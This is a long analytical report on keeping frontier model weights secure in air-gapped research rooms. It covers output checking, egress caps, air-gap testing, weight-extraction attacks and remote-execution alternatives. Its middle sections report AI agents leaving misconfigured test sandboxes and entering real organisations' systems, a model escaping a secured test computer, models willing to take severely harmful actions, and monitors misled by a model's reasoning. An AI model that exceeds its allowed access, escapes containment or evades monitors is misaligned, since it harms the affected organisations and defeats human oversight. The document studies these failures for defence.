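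The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY. Researchers who use it send in code and see only summary results, which they view on the secure system through a tool called Airlock. Airlock automatically restricts very large files and certain file types. Researchers who want to take results out check them first, then explain each file on a request form. Two trained checkers who have passed an exam then mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected (Bennett Institute, *Output checking helps to keep private data safe*, 2025). The checkers can't see the raw data either.

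The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives figures for 447 requests made between July 2021 and October 2022:

- The median request contained five files.
- Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven.
- In a sample of 75 requests, about 55% took less than ten minutes to review and about 95% took less than half an hour.

These are times to the first answer, so a researcher who had to make changes waited longer. OpenSAFELY now aims to answer within five working days, according to its *Review process for release requests*. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had a similar target of five days.

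Most of the delay is therefore waiting, which a developer could shorten by hiring more checkers. If 50 researchers each made one request a day, and two checkers each spent 15 minutes on every request, the work would occupy about three full-time staff. Researchers inside an isolated room can see their results immediately and need approval only for what they take away. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends letting project members see each other's screens, because they then make fewer requests. On an isolated network this is safe if both screens are inside.

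Countries disagree about how much checking is necessary. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) found that Australia, Germany and the UK, among others, checked every output. Denmark checked everything from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest, while Sweden and the European Central Bank trusted researchers to check their own.

### Error rates and automation

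There seem to be no published figures on how often checkers miss a problem. Chien (2024), in *ABS DataLab output checking tools*, writes that manual review at the Australian Bureau of Statistics is not cost-effective and can introduce errors. In their 2024 guide, Green and colleagues suggest counting the problems that one checker misses and another catches, though they say data services have not agreed on what to measure.

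That count would allow an estimate of how many problems the checks missed. Suppose two checkers review the same files independently. One finds 40 problems, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second checker has found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If that checker also finds 60% of all problems, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. Together they have found 46, so both have missed about four. This works for honest mistakes, but not if someone has deliberately hidden something, because both checkers would probably miss it.

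Software can handle the simplest checks, such as confirming that every count in a table is above a minimum. The ONS, which supports more than 800 research projects, has been testing a tool that flags possible problems for human checkers. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* says the tool is meant to support those checkers, not replace them.

The hardest check to automate is whether results that are harmless separately reveal a secret together. In an example from the 2020 report by Green and colleagues, one table gives the highest salary among people aged 18 to 23 as €25,000, and another gives €35,000 for those aged 18 to 24. Someone aged 24 must therefore earn €35,000. Checking a new result against 10,000 old ones takes 10,000 comparisons, but checking it against every pair of them takes about 50 million, and against every group of three about 167 billion. A result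 could also reveal a secret when combined with future ones, so Green and colleagues call the problem unsolvable in theory. Composition attacks on model weights exploit the same weakness.

### Where the comparison fails

People who check outputs from health data look for anyone a reader could identify, and they can often spot the problem by reading the output. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the rules of a British service for long-term health studies, bars any output with a count below ten. Checkers can't spot stolen weights this way, because weights are numbers and so are most legitimate results.

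Checkers also assume that researchers are honest. The 2024 guide's assumptions for output checking include that the researcher is not falsifying results to extract data or hiding information in the file. It calls both assumptions reasonable and supported by good evidence. Someone designing an isolated room has to assume that a researcher might falsify results or hide information in this way.

Model weights are easier than medical records to protect with a cap on outgoing data because they are so large. One patient's diagnosis fits in a few bytes, so no useful limit on file sizes can protect it. A thief needs a large part of a model, and RAND doubts that 1% of the weights would be of much use. A cap can therefore protect weights even when reviewers miss something.

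The closest parallel in health research is the bulk theft of records. In April 2026, data on participants in UK Biobank, a medical database covering more than 500,000 volunteers, appeared for sale on a Chinese website. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), someone had taken the data off its cloud research platform in breach of an agreement with the researchers and their institutions. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that UK Biobank suspended access while it added a strict limit on the size of exported files, and would monitor exports daily. UK Biobank is also developing an automatic checking system, due around the end of 2026. The size limit is the control that transfers best to model weights.

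### A feature dictionary, an adapter, a list and a chart

A feature dictionary from a sparse autoencoder with a million features, for a model of width 16,384, takes about 66 GB, more than RAND's monthly cap for the whole network. Half of that is the encoder, which researchers could leave behind because colleagues outside don't have the model activations needed to use it. The decoder alone takes 33 GB, or 16 GB at one byte per number. Colleagues who only want to study a thousand interesting features would need just 33 MB of the decoder.

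A fine-tuned adapter is much smaller. A common type, LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + BA

If W is 16,384 by 16,384, B might be 16,384 by 16 and A might be 16 by 16,384. B and A together take about 1 MB, compared with 537 MB for W. An adapter for four such matrices in each of a hundred layers takes about 420 MB.

The table compares these files with a list of short feature labels and a chart.

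| Result | Size | Share of a 50 GB monthly cap | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, saved as an image | 100 KB | 0.0002% | Whether the visible part makes sense |
| A million labels of 60 bytes each | 60 MB | 0.12% | Any label, but reading them all would take months |
| Adapter | 420 MB | 0.84% | Format and size, but not the meaning of the numbers |
| Feature dictionary | 66 GB | 131% | Format and size, but not the meaning of the numbers |

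At three seconds per label, one person would need about 21 working weeks to read the list. A language model could read it far faster, but someone might write a label to mislead that model.

### What these files reveal about the weights

A genuine chart and the labels both reveal almost nothing about individual weights, but the labels may show which dangerous subjects the model contains information about or which features are involved in its safeguards.

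Nobody can work out W from an adapter alone, because the same change BA could be added to any starting matrix. Training B and A uses the original weights, so the adapter may contain some trace of them, though it is unclear how much. A bigger danger is that someone merges the adapter into the model and exports the result, which is a complete, slightly altered copy of the model. Reviewers should therefore accept only unmerged adapters.

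A dictionary for one layer describes the directions the model uses in that layer, but not how it computes them. A transcoder is more sensitive because it imitates part of the model's computation, and a set covering every layer could serve as a rough substitute for much of the model. Natural language autoencoders contain altered copies of the model, so they need the same protection as the weights.

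Sometimes ordinary outputs reveal weights almost exactly. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose paper RAND cites, recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20, using only information about token scores from the public service. The final matrix turns a fairly short vector into scores for every possible token, so enough scores reveal the matrix's structure. For a model of width 16,384 with 100,000 possible tokens, that matrix has 1.6 billion numbers, only 0.16% of a trillion-parameter model. But reviewers still can't assume a file is safe just because it contains no weights.

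Large amounts of text can also be valuable. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could train another model to imitate them. A 50 GB allowance would hold roughly 12 billion tokens of plain text, which is a lot of training material.

### What human review can't catch

A reviewer can judge whether a chart looks plausible but can't rule out hidden data in the file. Files of numbers are harder to review, because a genuine adapter and a stolen piece of the model may look the same to a person. More training for reviewers would not fix this, and software that looks for hidden data can miss methods its makers did not anticipate.

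It is more effective to leave less room for concealment. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service, which gives researchers access to health data, asks them where possible to have the underlying counts approved and to draw the graph outside, according to its checking procedures (HBS (2026) also bans graphs with embedded data). The purpose there is to protect patients, but the same rule would help with weights. A chart of 200 points, with both coordinates rounded to three digits, needs about 10 bits per coordinate:

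200 × 2 × 10 = 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes

The image took 100 KB. A thief who used the full capacity of every file would need five million such images to take out a 500 GB model, but a billion of these short lists of numbers. A gateway could check a list's format, round the numbers itself and write them to a new file, so that nothing else in the original gets out.

For important results, a reviewer could also rerun the researcher's code on a separate machine and release that machine's output instead of the researcher's file. This removes anything the researcher added by hand, but a dishonest researcher could write code that hides weights in its output, so someone would have to read the code too. Small differences between chips may change the last digits of the results, which is another reason to round them.

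Adapters and dictionaries can't shrink nearly as much without becoming useless. If the developer releases any, it should count every byte against the egress budget, as if those bytes were stolen weights.

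## Does isolation hold in practice?

A security team can remove every port and cable it knows about and still miss a way for data to leave the room. The team has to keep trying to get data out itself to find what it missed.

### Testing the air gap

RAND's SL4 guidelines include an automatic test of isolation and a manual one. In the automatic test, the security team plants a harmless program inside the protected area. The program keeps trying to copy itself and to contact a server on the internet. If the server receives a message, the isolation has failed. Many networks for Secret and Top Secret material use tests like this, sometimes called blue-dye testing.

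The program has to try often, because an accidental connection can do harm quickly. Over an ordinary office link of 1 gigabit per second, the 500 GB version of a trillion-parameter model would take:

500 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

The version compressed to 144 GB would take about 19 minutes to copy out. A program that tests the room's isolation every minute gives staff a chance to unplug the cable in time, while a daily test might raise the alarm hours after a thief has finished.

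If no message arrives, either the isolation is working or the program has crashed. To tell which, the team can occasionally run the program on a spare machine that is connected to the internet and holds nothing secret, and check that the alarm goes off.

The program tries only the routes that its makers thought of, and it can't test whether guards would find a memory card in a shoe. In the manual test, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get information out. In place of the weights, they could use a file of random numbers of the same size, so that a successful attempt doesn't put the model at risk.

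RAND wants outside testers as early as SL3, and wants the developer to give them substantial funding, the system's design and code, and an employee's login so that they can act as a dishonest insider. They test each independent layer of security separately. If one layer fails, the whole system fails the test, even if another layer would have stopped the theft. Without this strict rule, a developer could believe it had eight layers of security when only one worked.

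Software can check for changes between tests. At SL3, RAND wants the software that protects the weights to be compared often with a locked reference copy. Staff have to correct any mismatch, even an honest mistake, because small mistakes add up. At SL4, every communication has to match a short list of understood behaviours, and anything else raises an alert. That would work well on a server that does the same job every day, but interpretability researchers do something new most days, so their network would produce many false alarms.

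People also have to inspect the room itself, as in RAND's monthly sweeps and weekly equipment checks. cyber.trackr.live's *DoD Compliance · STIG* reproduces headings from a US military checklist for areas with classified computers. The headings suggest that inspectors expect to find things such as unauthorised wireless devices, unapproved portable devices, and switches that let one keyboard and screen serve both a classified and an unclassified computer. The checklist has a separate item for changing between computers with a key combination, presumably because someone who presses the wrong keys could type a secret into the wrong machine.

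### How often do isolated networks connect by accident?

One expert told RAND that unintended communication events happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that run automatic tests. If that is right, accidental connections are routine even where staff take isolation seriously.

But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one interview with an unnamed expert and RAND cites no supporting document. It is also unclear what the expert was counting. An "event" could be a single stray message or a link that stayed open for a week. The 300 could be the total for one network, which would be almost one a day, or for many networks together.

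The size of the network matters too. If the figure describes a single network with 100,000 computers, that is 0.003 events per computer per year, and a room with 50 computers would have one about every seven years. If the network had only 1,000 computers, the same room would have 15 a year. A developer therefore can't use the estimate to predict how often its own room would leak, but the estimate is a good reason to run the test.

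Other evidence suggests that people often think a network is isolated when it isn't. Seán McGurk, a former US homeland security official, told FedScoop about more than 500 assessments of critical infrastructure around the world. Each time, someone said that there was no connection to the internet, and "in no instance did I ever find that to be accurate". On average, he found about 11 direct connections between the industrial equipment and the owner's business network. McGurk was working for a security company by then, so he had a commercial reason to stress the problem, and industrial sites have more reasons than an isolated room to share data with an office.

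Staff can create a connection without realising it. Williams (2013), in *Smart phone charging increases cyber threat*, reported that the US Army's network centre in South Korea detected 129 violations caused by smartphones in seven days. Most were by people who plugged a phone into a government computer to charge it and didn't know this was against the rules. Williams doesn't say that any of these computers were classified. But a phone has storage and a radio, so plugging one into an isolated computer could bridge the air gap.

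Audits have also found that organisations leave known weaknesses in place. In 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that Army, Navy and Air Force officials had not corrected problems from its earlier reports on safeguards for SIPRNET, the secret-level network from which Chelsea Manning had copied files. A later audit of 73 classified mobile devices in four military organisations found incomplete records, according to Air Force Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024). The records should have included each device's user, serial number and level of classification, because without these details nobody can be sure that a device is missing.

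RAND warns that a capable attacker can wait for an accidental connection or try to cause one. For example, the attacker might disrupt an important service, hoping engineers will connect outside equipment to repair it. RAND's SL5 ban on such equipment prevents this only if managers enforce it during an emergency.

### The AI tests that were not isolated

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that their models had left test environments that were supposed to be closed. These environments were sandboxes, which used software settings rather than a physical gap to isolate the programs inside from other systems.

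Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models were taking hacking tests that an outside company had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems without having to break out of the test environment.

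Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the cause as a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open. Anthropic found three of the incidents in late July, when it went looking after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. It did not find the earliest, from January 2026, until August, because its first search had overlooked a set of test records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed anything either.

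Misconfiguration is a common cause of leaks in general. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 US data breaches, over 11% of which involved an organisation accidentally disclosing information. In 2023, Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, 76 times the size of the 500 GB model, through one access token with the wrong permissions.

Checking records afterwards is a poor way to find an open connection. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. If someone had reviewed a random 1% of the runs, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been:

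1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, by contrast, would have revealed the problem before the first run. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every internet path, or monitoring the runs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and tells them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), since a claim can be wrong.

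OpenAI (2026) ran its models in what it called a "highly isolated environment", where the only network access was to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that blocking direct internet access "proved insufficient" when programs could reach shared services that had their own connections. A planted program that only tried to connect directly would probably have failed, making the isolation appear to work. The company is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation and automatic probes that regularly test the controls. It is also stopping programs from changing their own network limits.

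The package mirror described in the previous section does the same job as OpenAI's service, but staff load it by hand, so it has no outside connection to exploit. A Weight Enclave is more exposed because it has network connections, but someone who broke out through one of them would still have to get past the hardware limit and the air gap around the SL5 Network.

Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Both developers confirmed the incidents. Another incident, at the UK's AI Security Institute, is weaker evidence about isolation because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

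None of this shows that a real air gap fails. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In the three it reported in July, no model copied itself out. But the people in charge were wrong about whether their systems were connected, and those running an isolated room could make the same mistake. Before each session, someone should run the test program on every machine, list every service each machine can reach, and compare the list with the approved one.

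### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Agents are useful for interpretability, as in the audit where they searched for the flaws deliberately put into a model. An agent inside an isolated room would have much of a researcher's access to the weights.

The draft SL5 Standard has no specific measures yet against AI models that act as insiders, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences to overlap substantially with those against foreign states. This is reasonable for theft over a network, because a bandwidth limit restricts an AI agent as much as a spy, but other controls depend on the insider being human.

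| Control | Against a dishonest researcher | Against an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | They may reveal debts, lies or foreign contacts | Tests of the model's behaviour are the nearest equivalent |
| Search at the door | Guards may find a hidden storage device | The agent has nothing to hide on its body, but a person may carry out a file it has prepared |
| Two-person approval | Two people have to work together | Two copies of one model may make the same bad decision |
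| Cap on outgoing data | It limits what anyone can take | It works equally well if the agent can't change the equipment |
| Signed code | Someone tests each program before it runs | The same applies, but an agent may write far more programs than people can check |

Behaviour tests are not yet a good substitute for background checks. Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not revealed that its models could behave this badly. It later built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour had worried the company most, was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models were willing to in about 30%. Anthropic was unsure how well these results would apply to real systems.

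The two-person rule can also be weaker if both approvers are copies of one AI model. In Nevo's example, each person has a 2% chance of being willing to leak the weights. If two people decide independently, the chance that both are willing is 0.02², or one in 2,500. If two copies of a model replace them, and a training flaw affects both copies in the same way, the chance is still one in 50. Real copies may behave somewhat differently because they see different information, but it would be safer to have a person or an unrelated model give the second approval.

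An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the monitor runs on an unrelated model. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, though they would have caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. An isolated room should therefore have monitors that check an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning.

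An agent may also cause a leak without intending to steal anything. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its incidents had goals of their own or tried to hide what they were doing. They were trying to finish the exercise, and they tended to explain away evidence that the systems they had reached were real. A researcher who finds an open network socket in a secure room will usually know that using it is forbidden, but an agent might use it to download a missing software package.

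These agents can also run for a long time, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work in each run in Anthropic's four incidents. Nobody can watch a screen closely for 34 hours, so developers need automatic limits on how long an agent runs and what it can reach.

It would make sense to run each agent in its own sandbox inside the air-gapped network, so that the air gap remains if the sandbox fails. The agent would have no administrator rights and no access to the transfer station that writes discs. It should not approve its own files for release or choose which files a courier carries.

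The skills that make agents risky also make them good at testing isolation. Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test try to escape the sandbox before an evaluation begins, with close human supervision, no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox around the first. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), an early version of Mythos got out of a secured test computer in a similar exercise after a researcher urged it to try.

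Future models may be much harder to contain. Thiergart argued in 2025 that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, and that strong containment could only give people time to find better solutions. Nobody can test that claim yet. For current agents, a physical gap is a much stronger barrier than the software settings that failed in 2026, because an agent can't plug in a cable and would need an existing route or a person to carry something out of the room.

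### Who isolates advanced models now?

Governments already run advanced models on isolated networks. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. In January 2025, OpenAI announced it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at two other national laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

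Other developers offer something similar. In April 2025, Google announced that customers would be able to run Gemini on their own premises, including on air-gapped systems. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said that only people working in classified environments could use them.

These are deployments, in which people use a finished model. The isolation is mainly meant to protect the government's secrets, such as the intelligence reports that analysts paste into a prompt. It also protects the weights, but most users never need access to them. In an isolated room for research, the weights are the secret, and the people inside need to read, copy and alter them. Deployments show that a large model can run without the internet, but they provide little evidence about whether interpretability researchers could work offline, or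 whether guards could stop those researchers from taking the weights out.

A government test that Anthropic described in August 2025 comes closer. Anthropic wrote that it had placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, could check whether the model increased nuclear risks. The isolated network let experts ask questions they could not have typed into a public service. But this kind of test needs only prompts and answers, so it is not research on weights.

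Developers have said less about their own research environments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept much of its proprietary technology on offline systems, controlled entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans, and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. Of these examples, this is the closest to an isolated room. But "proprietary technology" could mean code or training methods as well as weights, and OpenAI's test environment in 2026 was not offline.

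Anthropic blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. These measures and its limits on outgoing data bring the company closer to an air gap, but the clusters are still on a network. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND asks for a completely isolated network at SL5, one level higher.

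Government institutes can do some research on weights without a secure room, because several powerful models are free to download. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its lie-detection probes on one of them, Kimi-K2.5. The institute would need a secure room only if a developer let it hold the weights of a closed model.

Practice in 2025 was far from the designs in RAND's report and the draft SL5 Standard. Thiergart said that May that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops.

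## What does isolation cost research, and when would a weaker arrangement do?

A developer that moved interpretability research from laptops into an isolated room would have to pay for the building, and its researchers would lose time every day. Some of these drawbacks are easy to estimate, but the biggest, the effect on the research itself, is not.

### Buildings, chips and queues

Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. That figure is for whole data centres. A room for 50 researchers would cost far less, because it needs only enough chips to run a model, not to train one from scratch.

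Those chips are hard to share. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers run arbitrary code on large models. Arbitrary code from one user could interfere with another's experiment, so each user needs a separate running copy of the model. An isolated room that allows free code has the same problem. Goodfire ran a trillion-parameter model on one machine with eight chips, so ten researchers working at once would need about 80. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, that comes to:

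80 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $2.1 million per year

The salaries of ten researchers at a leading developer could easily exceed this amount. Training dictionaries would require more chips, which nobody outside the room could use when they were idle.

Searches at the door take time too. If a careful search takes five minutes and 50 people leave at five o'clock with one guard to search them, the last person gets out after nine. Five guards would cut the longest wait to 50 minutes, and staggered shifts would cut it further. Travel also takes up outside auditors' time. An auditor who flies a day each way for a three-day visit spends two-fifths of the working week travelling.

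### Slower work and fewer people

Fixing software is harder on a locked-down network. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes moving a working interpretability service to a university supercomputer where the team did not have administrator rights. They had to replace the system that packaged the software and reconfigure much of it by hand, and the supercomputer's time limits made each test slower. They ran out of time for a full-scale version. Engineers in an isolated room would also be unable to look up error messages online or download missing libraries.

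Researchers would also lose their usual AI assistants, but this is easier to fix. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, Hugging Face's security team used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), instead of a commercial service to investigate a break-in. Staff could bring such a model into the room, or the developer could install its own model. The assistant would need chips to run on, and if it could run code, it would need the same restrictions as any other agent near the weights.

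Fewer researchers would also be eligible. RAND's limit is 50 people, and the SL5 vetting rules would exclude some candidates. By contrast, Heithoff and colleagues chose 16 researchers from seven countries for their pilot, mainly for their expertise and what they wanted to study.

Nobody has measured the combined effect on productivity. Volkov and colleagues asked about reductions ranging from 20% to a factor of ten, which for a team of 50 would be like losing between 10 and 45 people. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the costs varied widely.

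### Would any developer accept this?

Some sceptics with experience of high-security computing expect that no AI company would ever adopt SL5, and think the isolation requirement alone would put companies off. In their experience, organisations ask for very strong protection, reject the measures it requires, and settle for weaker ones that they claim are just as good. They also doubt that even the full list of measures could protect a file in regular use from a top-priority state operation for two years.

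Nevo thinks the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Nevo calls this "optionality" and argues that it does not in itself slow AI progress. Thiergart and colleagues take the same approach. They point out that a developer that wants security features in a chip has to influence the manufacturer years before the chip exists.

This is a good argument for preparing, but it only partly answers the sceptics. A developer that has prepared can adopt SL5 quickly, but switching would still slow its research, and it might refuse for that reason. Nevo's account of the incentives supports the sceptics. A company suffers only part of the harm when someone steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.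 Nevo therefore wants the government to pay for or lead much of the work, starting with small pilot sites that run finished models.

The sceptics' case is much weaker against a single isolated room. Most of the company could carry on as before.

### Could security reduce safety research?

Heavy restrictions could harm safety research more than capabilities work. A training run uses much the same code for weeks, so its engineers might need few approvals. But interpretability researchers may change their code dozens of times in an afternoon, and if every change needs approval, they may study something easier instead.

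There is some evidence that inconvenience affects which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, an exam on which guessing scores about 25%, although much better open-weight models were available. The survey ends in 2024 and can't separate the effect of inconvenience from that of chip prices, but it suggests that permission to study a large model is not enough if the work is difficult to set up.

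An isolated room could increase the amount of safety research done by outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. An auditor who can only send prompts would gain a great deal from a week in a room with the weights, even without a phone or the internet, but an employee of the developer who already has a notebook connected to the model would mostly be worse off there.

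But better security does not guarantee access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a September 2026 report that Anthropic did not include the UK's AI Security Institute in testing before the model's release, though it gave comparable US organisations access. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. UK officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist, a problem that a secure room would not solve.

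### Running code beside the model

Many projects that need more access than prompting gives can still do without an air-gapped room. One alternative is a remote execution service, such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs a researcher's code alongside a model on the service's computers. Researchers write ordinary code on their own laptops, and the NNsight package records the operations as a graph instead of running them. The server inserts those operations into the model's computation and sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

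This lets researchers record activations, compute gradients, edit values at any layer, train a small network on the activations, and test temporary changes to the weights. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a standard editing experiment on models of 3 billion parameters or more ran faster through NDIF than on a dedicated machine. NDIF also keeps models loaded, so researchers don't have to wait for them to load.

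Heithoff and colleagues tested a European version for about six weeks in 2025, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The 16 researchers rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and by late June they had sent more than 700 requests on their busiest day. They complained mainly about slow downloads of activations and occasional interruptions. They were volunteers who wanted free computing, so a developer's staff might be less enthusiastic if they were forced to switch.

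Neither service protects secret weights, because both host models that anyone can download. NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters so that they can't damage the original, but a user could steal secret weights from the copy. Even if NDIF blocked commands that read weights, users could work out a weight matrix from enough inputs and outputs, because NNsight lets them change the input to any part of the model and read the output.

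An output cap would limit this attack. At the 17 MB a month calculated earlier, one user would need more than two and a half years to take out a single 537 MB matrix, and a trillion-parameter model is the size of about 3,700 such matrices. A service with this cap would be a version of RAND's alternative B. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could feasibly use their system with closed models. Requests to it would be easier to check than ordinary scripts, because the server receives an explicit list of operations before running anything.

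### Returning activations but not weights

A narrower interface returns activations and perhaps accepts edits, but does not run the researcher's code. Activations and gradients could still reveal the weights. To reduce that risk, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests using an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers, or bringing evaluators on site.

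In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-funded study, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate these dangers using workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. They rate the risk of theft as high when outsiders can read a model's internals and medium when outsiders can change them. They rate the risk of tampering as high when outsiders can make changes. But they put activations and weights in the same category, so a developer can't use the ratings to work out how much safer it would be to expose only activations.

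Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that auditors need activations because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but models' recognition of tests is a real problem for auditors.

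This experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which the usual public service doesn't allow, but it didn't require access to activations or weights. Other evidence does depend on activations. Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into text to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. It found signs of this at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model stated. A developer could run the probes and the tool on its own servers and send auditors only the scores and descriptions.

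Apollo Research also wants auditors to be able to use any internal controls that make a model less likely to treat a situation as a test. Auditors could switch such a control on and off without seeing how it works. An interface could therefore support much of an audit if the developer built these functions and kept adding new ones.

### Confidential computing and sealed hardware

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip proves to whoever holds the key that it is genuine and running approved software. It then receives the key and decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. This can stop a cloud company's administrator, or malware on the host computer, from copying the weights.

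It doesn't stop approved software from sending the weights out. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only code that staff have audited and signed in advance, and that outputs only the model's response. These conditions suit a public chatbot but rule out most interpretability research.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing in 2024, though it was not ready for production, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in it in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor. Vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so they do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine.

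That exclusion is a serious weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, and showed how an attacker could use such keys to fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. Confidential computing therefore can't yet replace guards and locked racks. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not rely on the main processor, but it is still far from being a product developers can buy.

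RAND's proposed sealed hardware, a tamper-proof device that never outputs the weights, would go further. RAND did not settle how such devices would exchange weights during training or keep gradients from leaking the weights. Even a perfect device would not let researchers record the model's activations or edit its circuits.

### Can researchers study a different model?

The simplest way to avoid the risk is to study a model whose weights are already public. NDIF offers remote access to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and researchers can register for free. Larger models are available elsewhere, including the trillion-parameter Kimi models that Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute have studied.

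Research methods that work on small models often work on larger ones too. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers applied existing circuit analysis techniques to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found that they still worked, but the researchers' explanation of what the important components represented held up only partly in further tests. In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful features in Claude 3 Sonnet, after earlier using them on a one-layer model.

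Findings about behaviour transfer less reliably from one model to another. Anthropic researchers trained models of several sizes to misbehave when given a trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. It persisted most in the largest models, so a test on a small one could have wrongly suggested that the training would work on larger ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also cite evidence that some abilities appear only in the largest models. Even an open-weight model of the same size has had different training, so testing it can't show whether a particular closed model has a hidden behaviour.

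Researchers can develop and debug a method on an open-weight model, then run the final experiments on the guarded model. This leaves far less work to do under restrictions.

| Arrangement | Research it permits | What it stops | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote execution with an output cap | Most recording, editing, gradients and training of small networks | Bulk theft through the service | Works for open-weight models; a closed model would need added protections |
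| Activation interface | Probes, steering and other planned tests | Direct copying, if the developer limits what it returns | Tools exist, but outsiders rarely get access |
| Confidential computing | Fixed, approved programs | Theft by administrators or malware on the host | Available on some chips, but weak against physical attack |
| Sealed hardware | Prompts and limited fine-tuning | Direct copying, even by insiders | A proposal |
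| Open-weight or smaller model | Anything, including unrestricted code | Nothing needs protecting | Widely used |

### Sorting five projects

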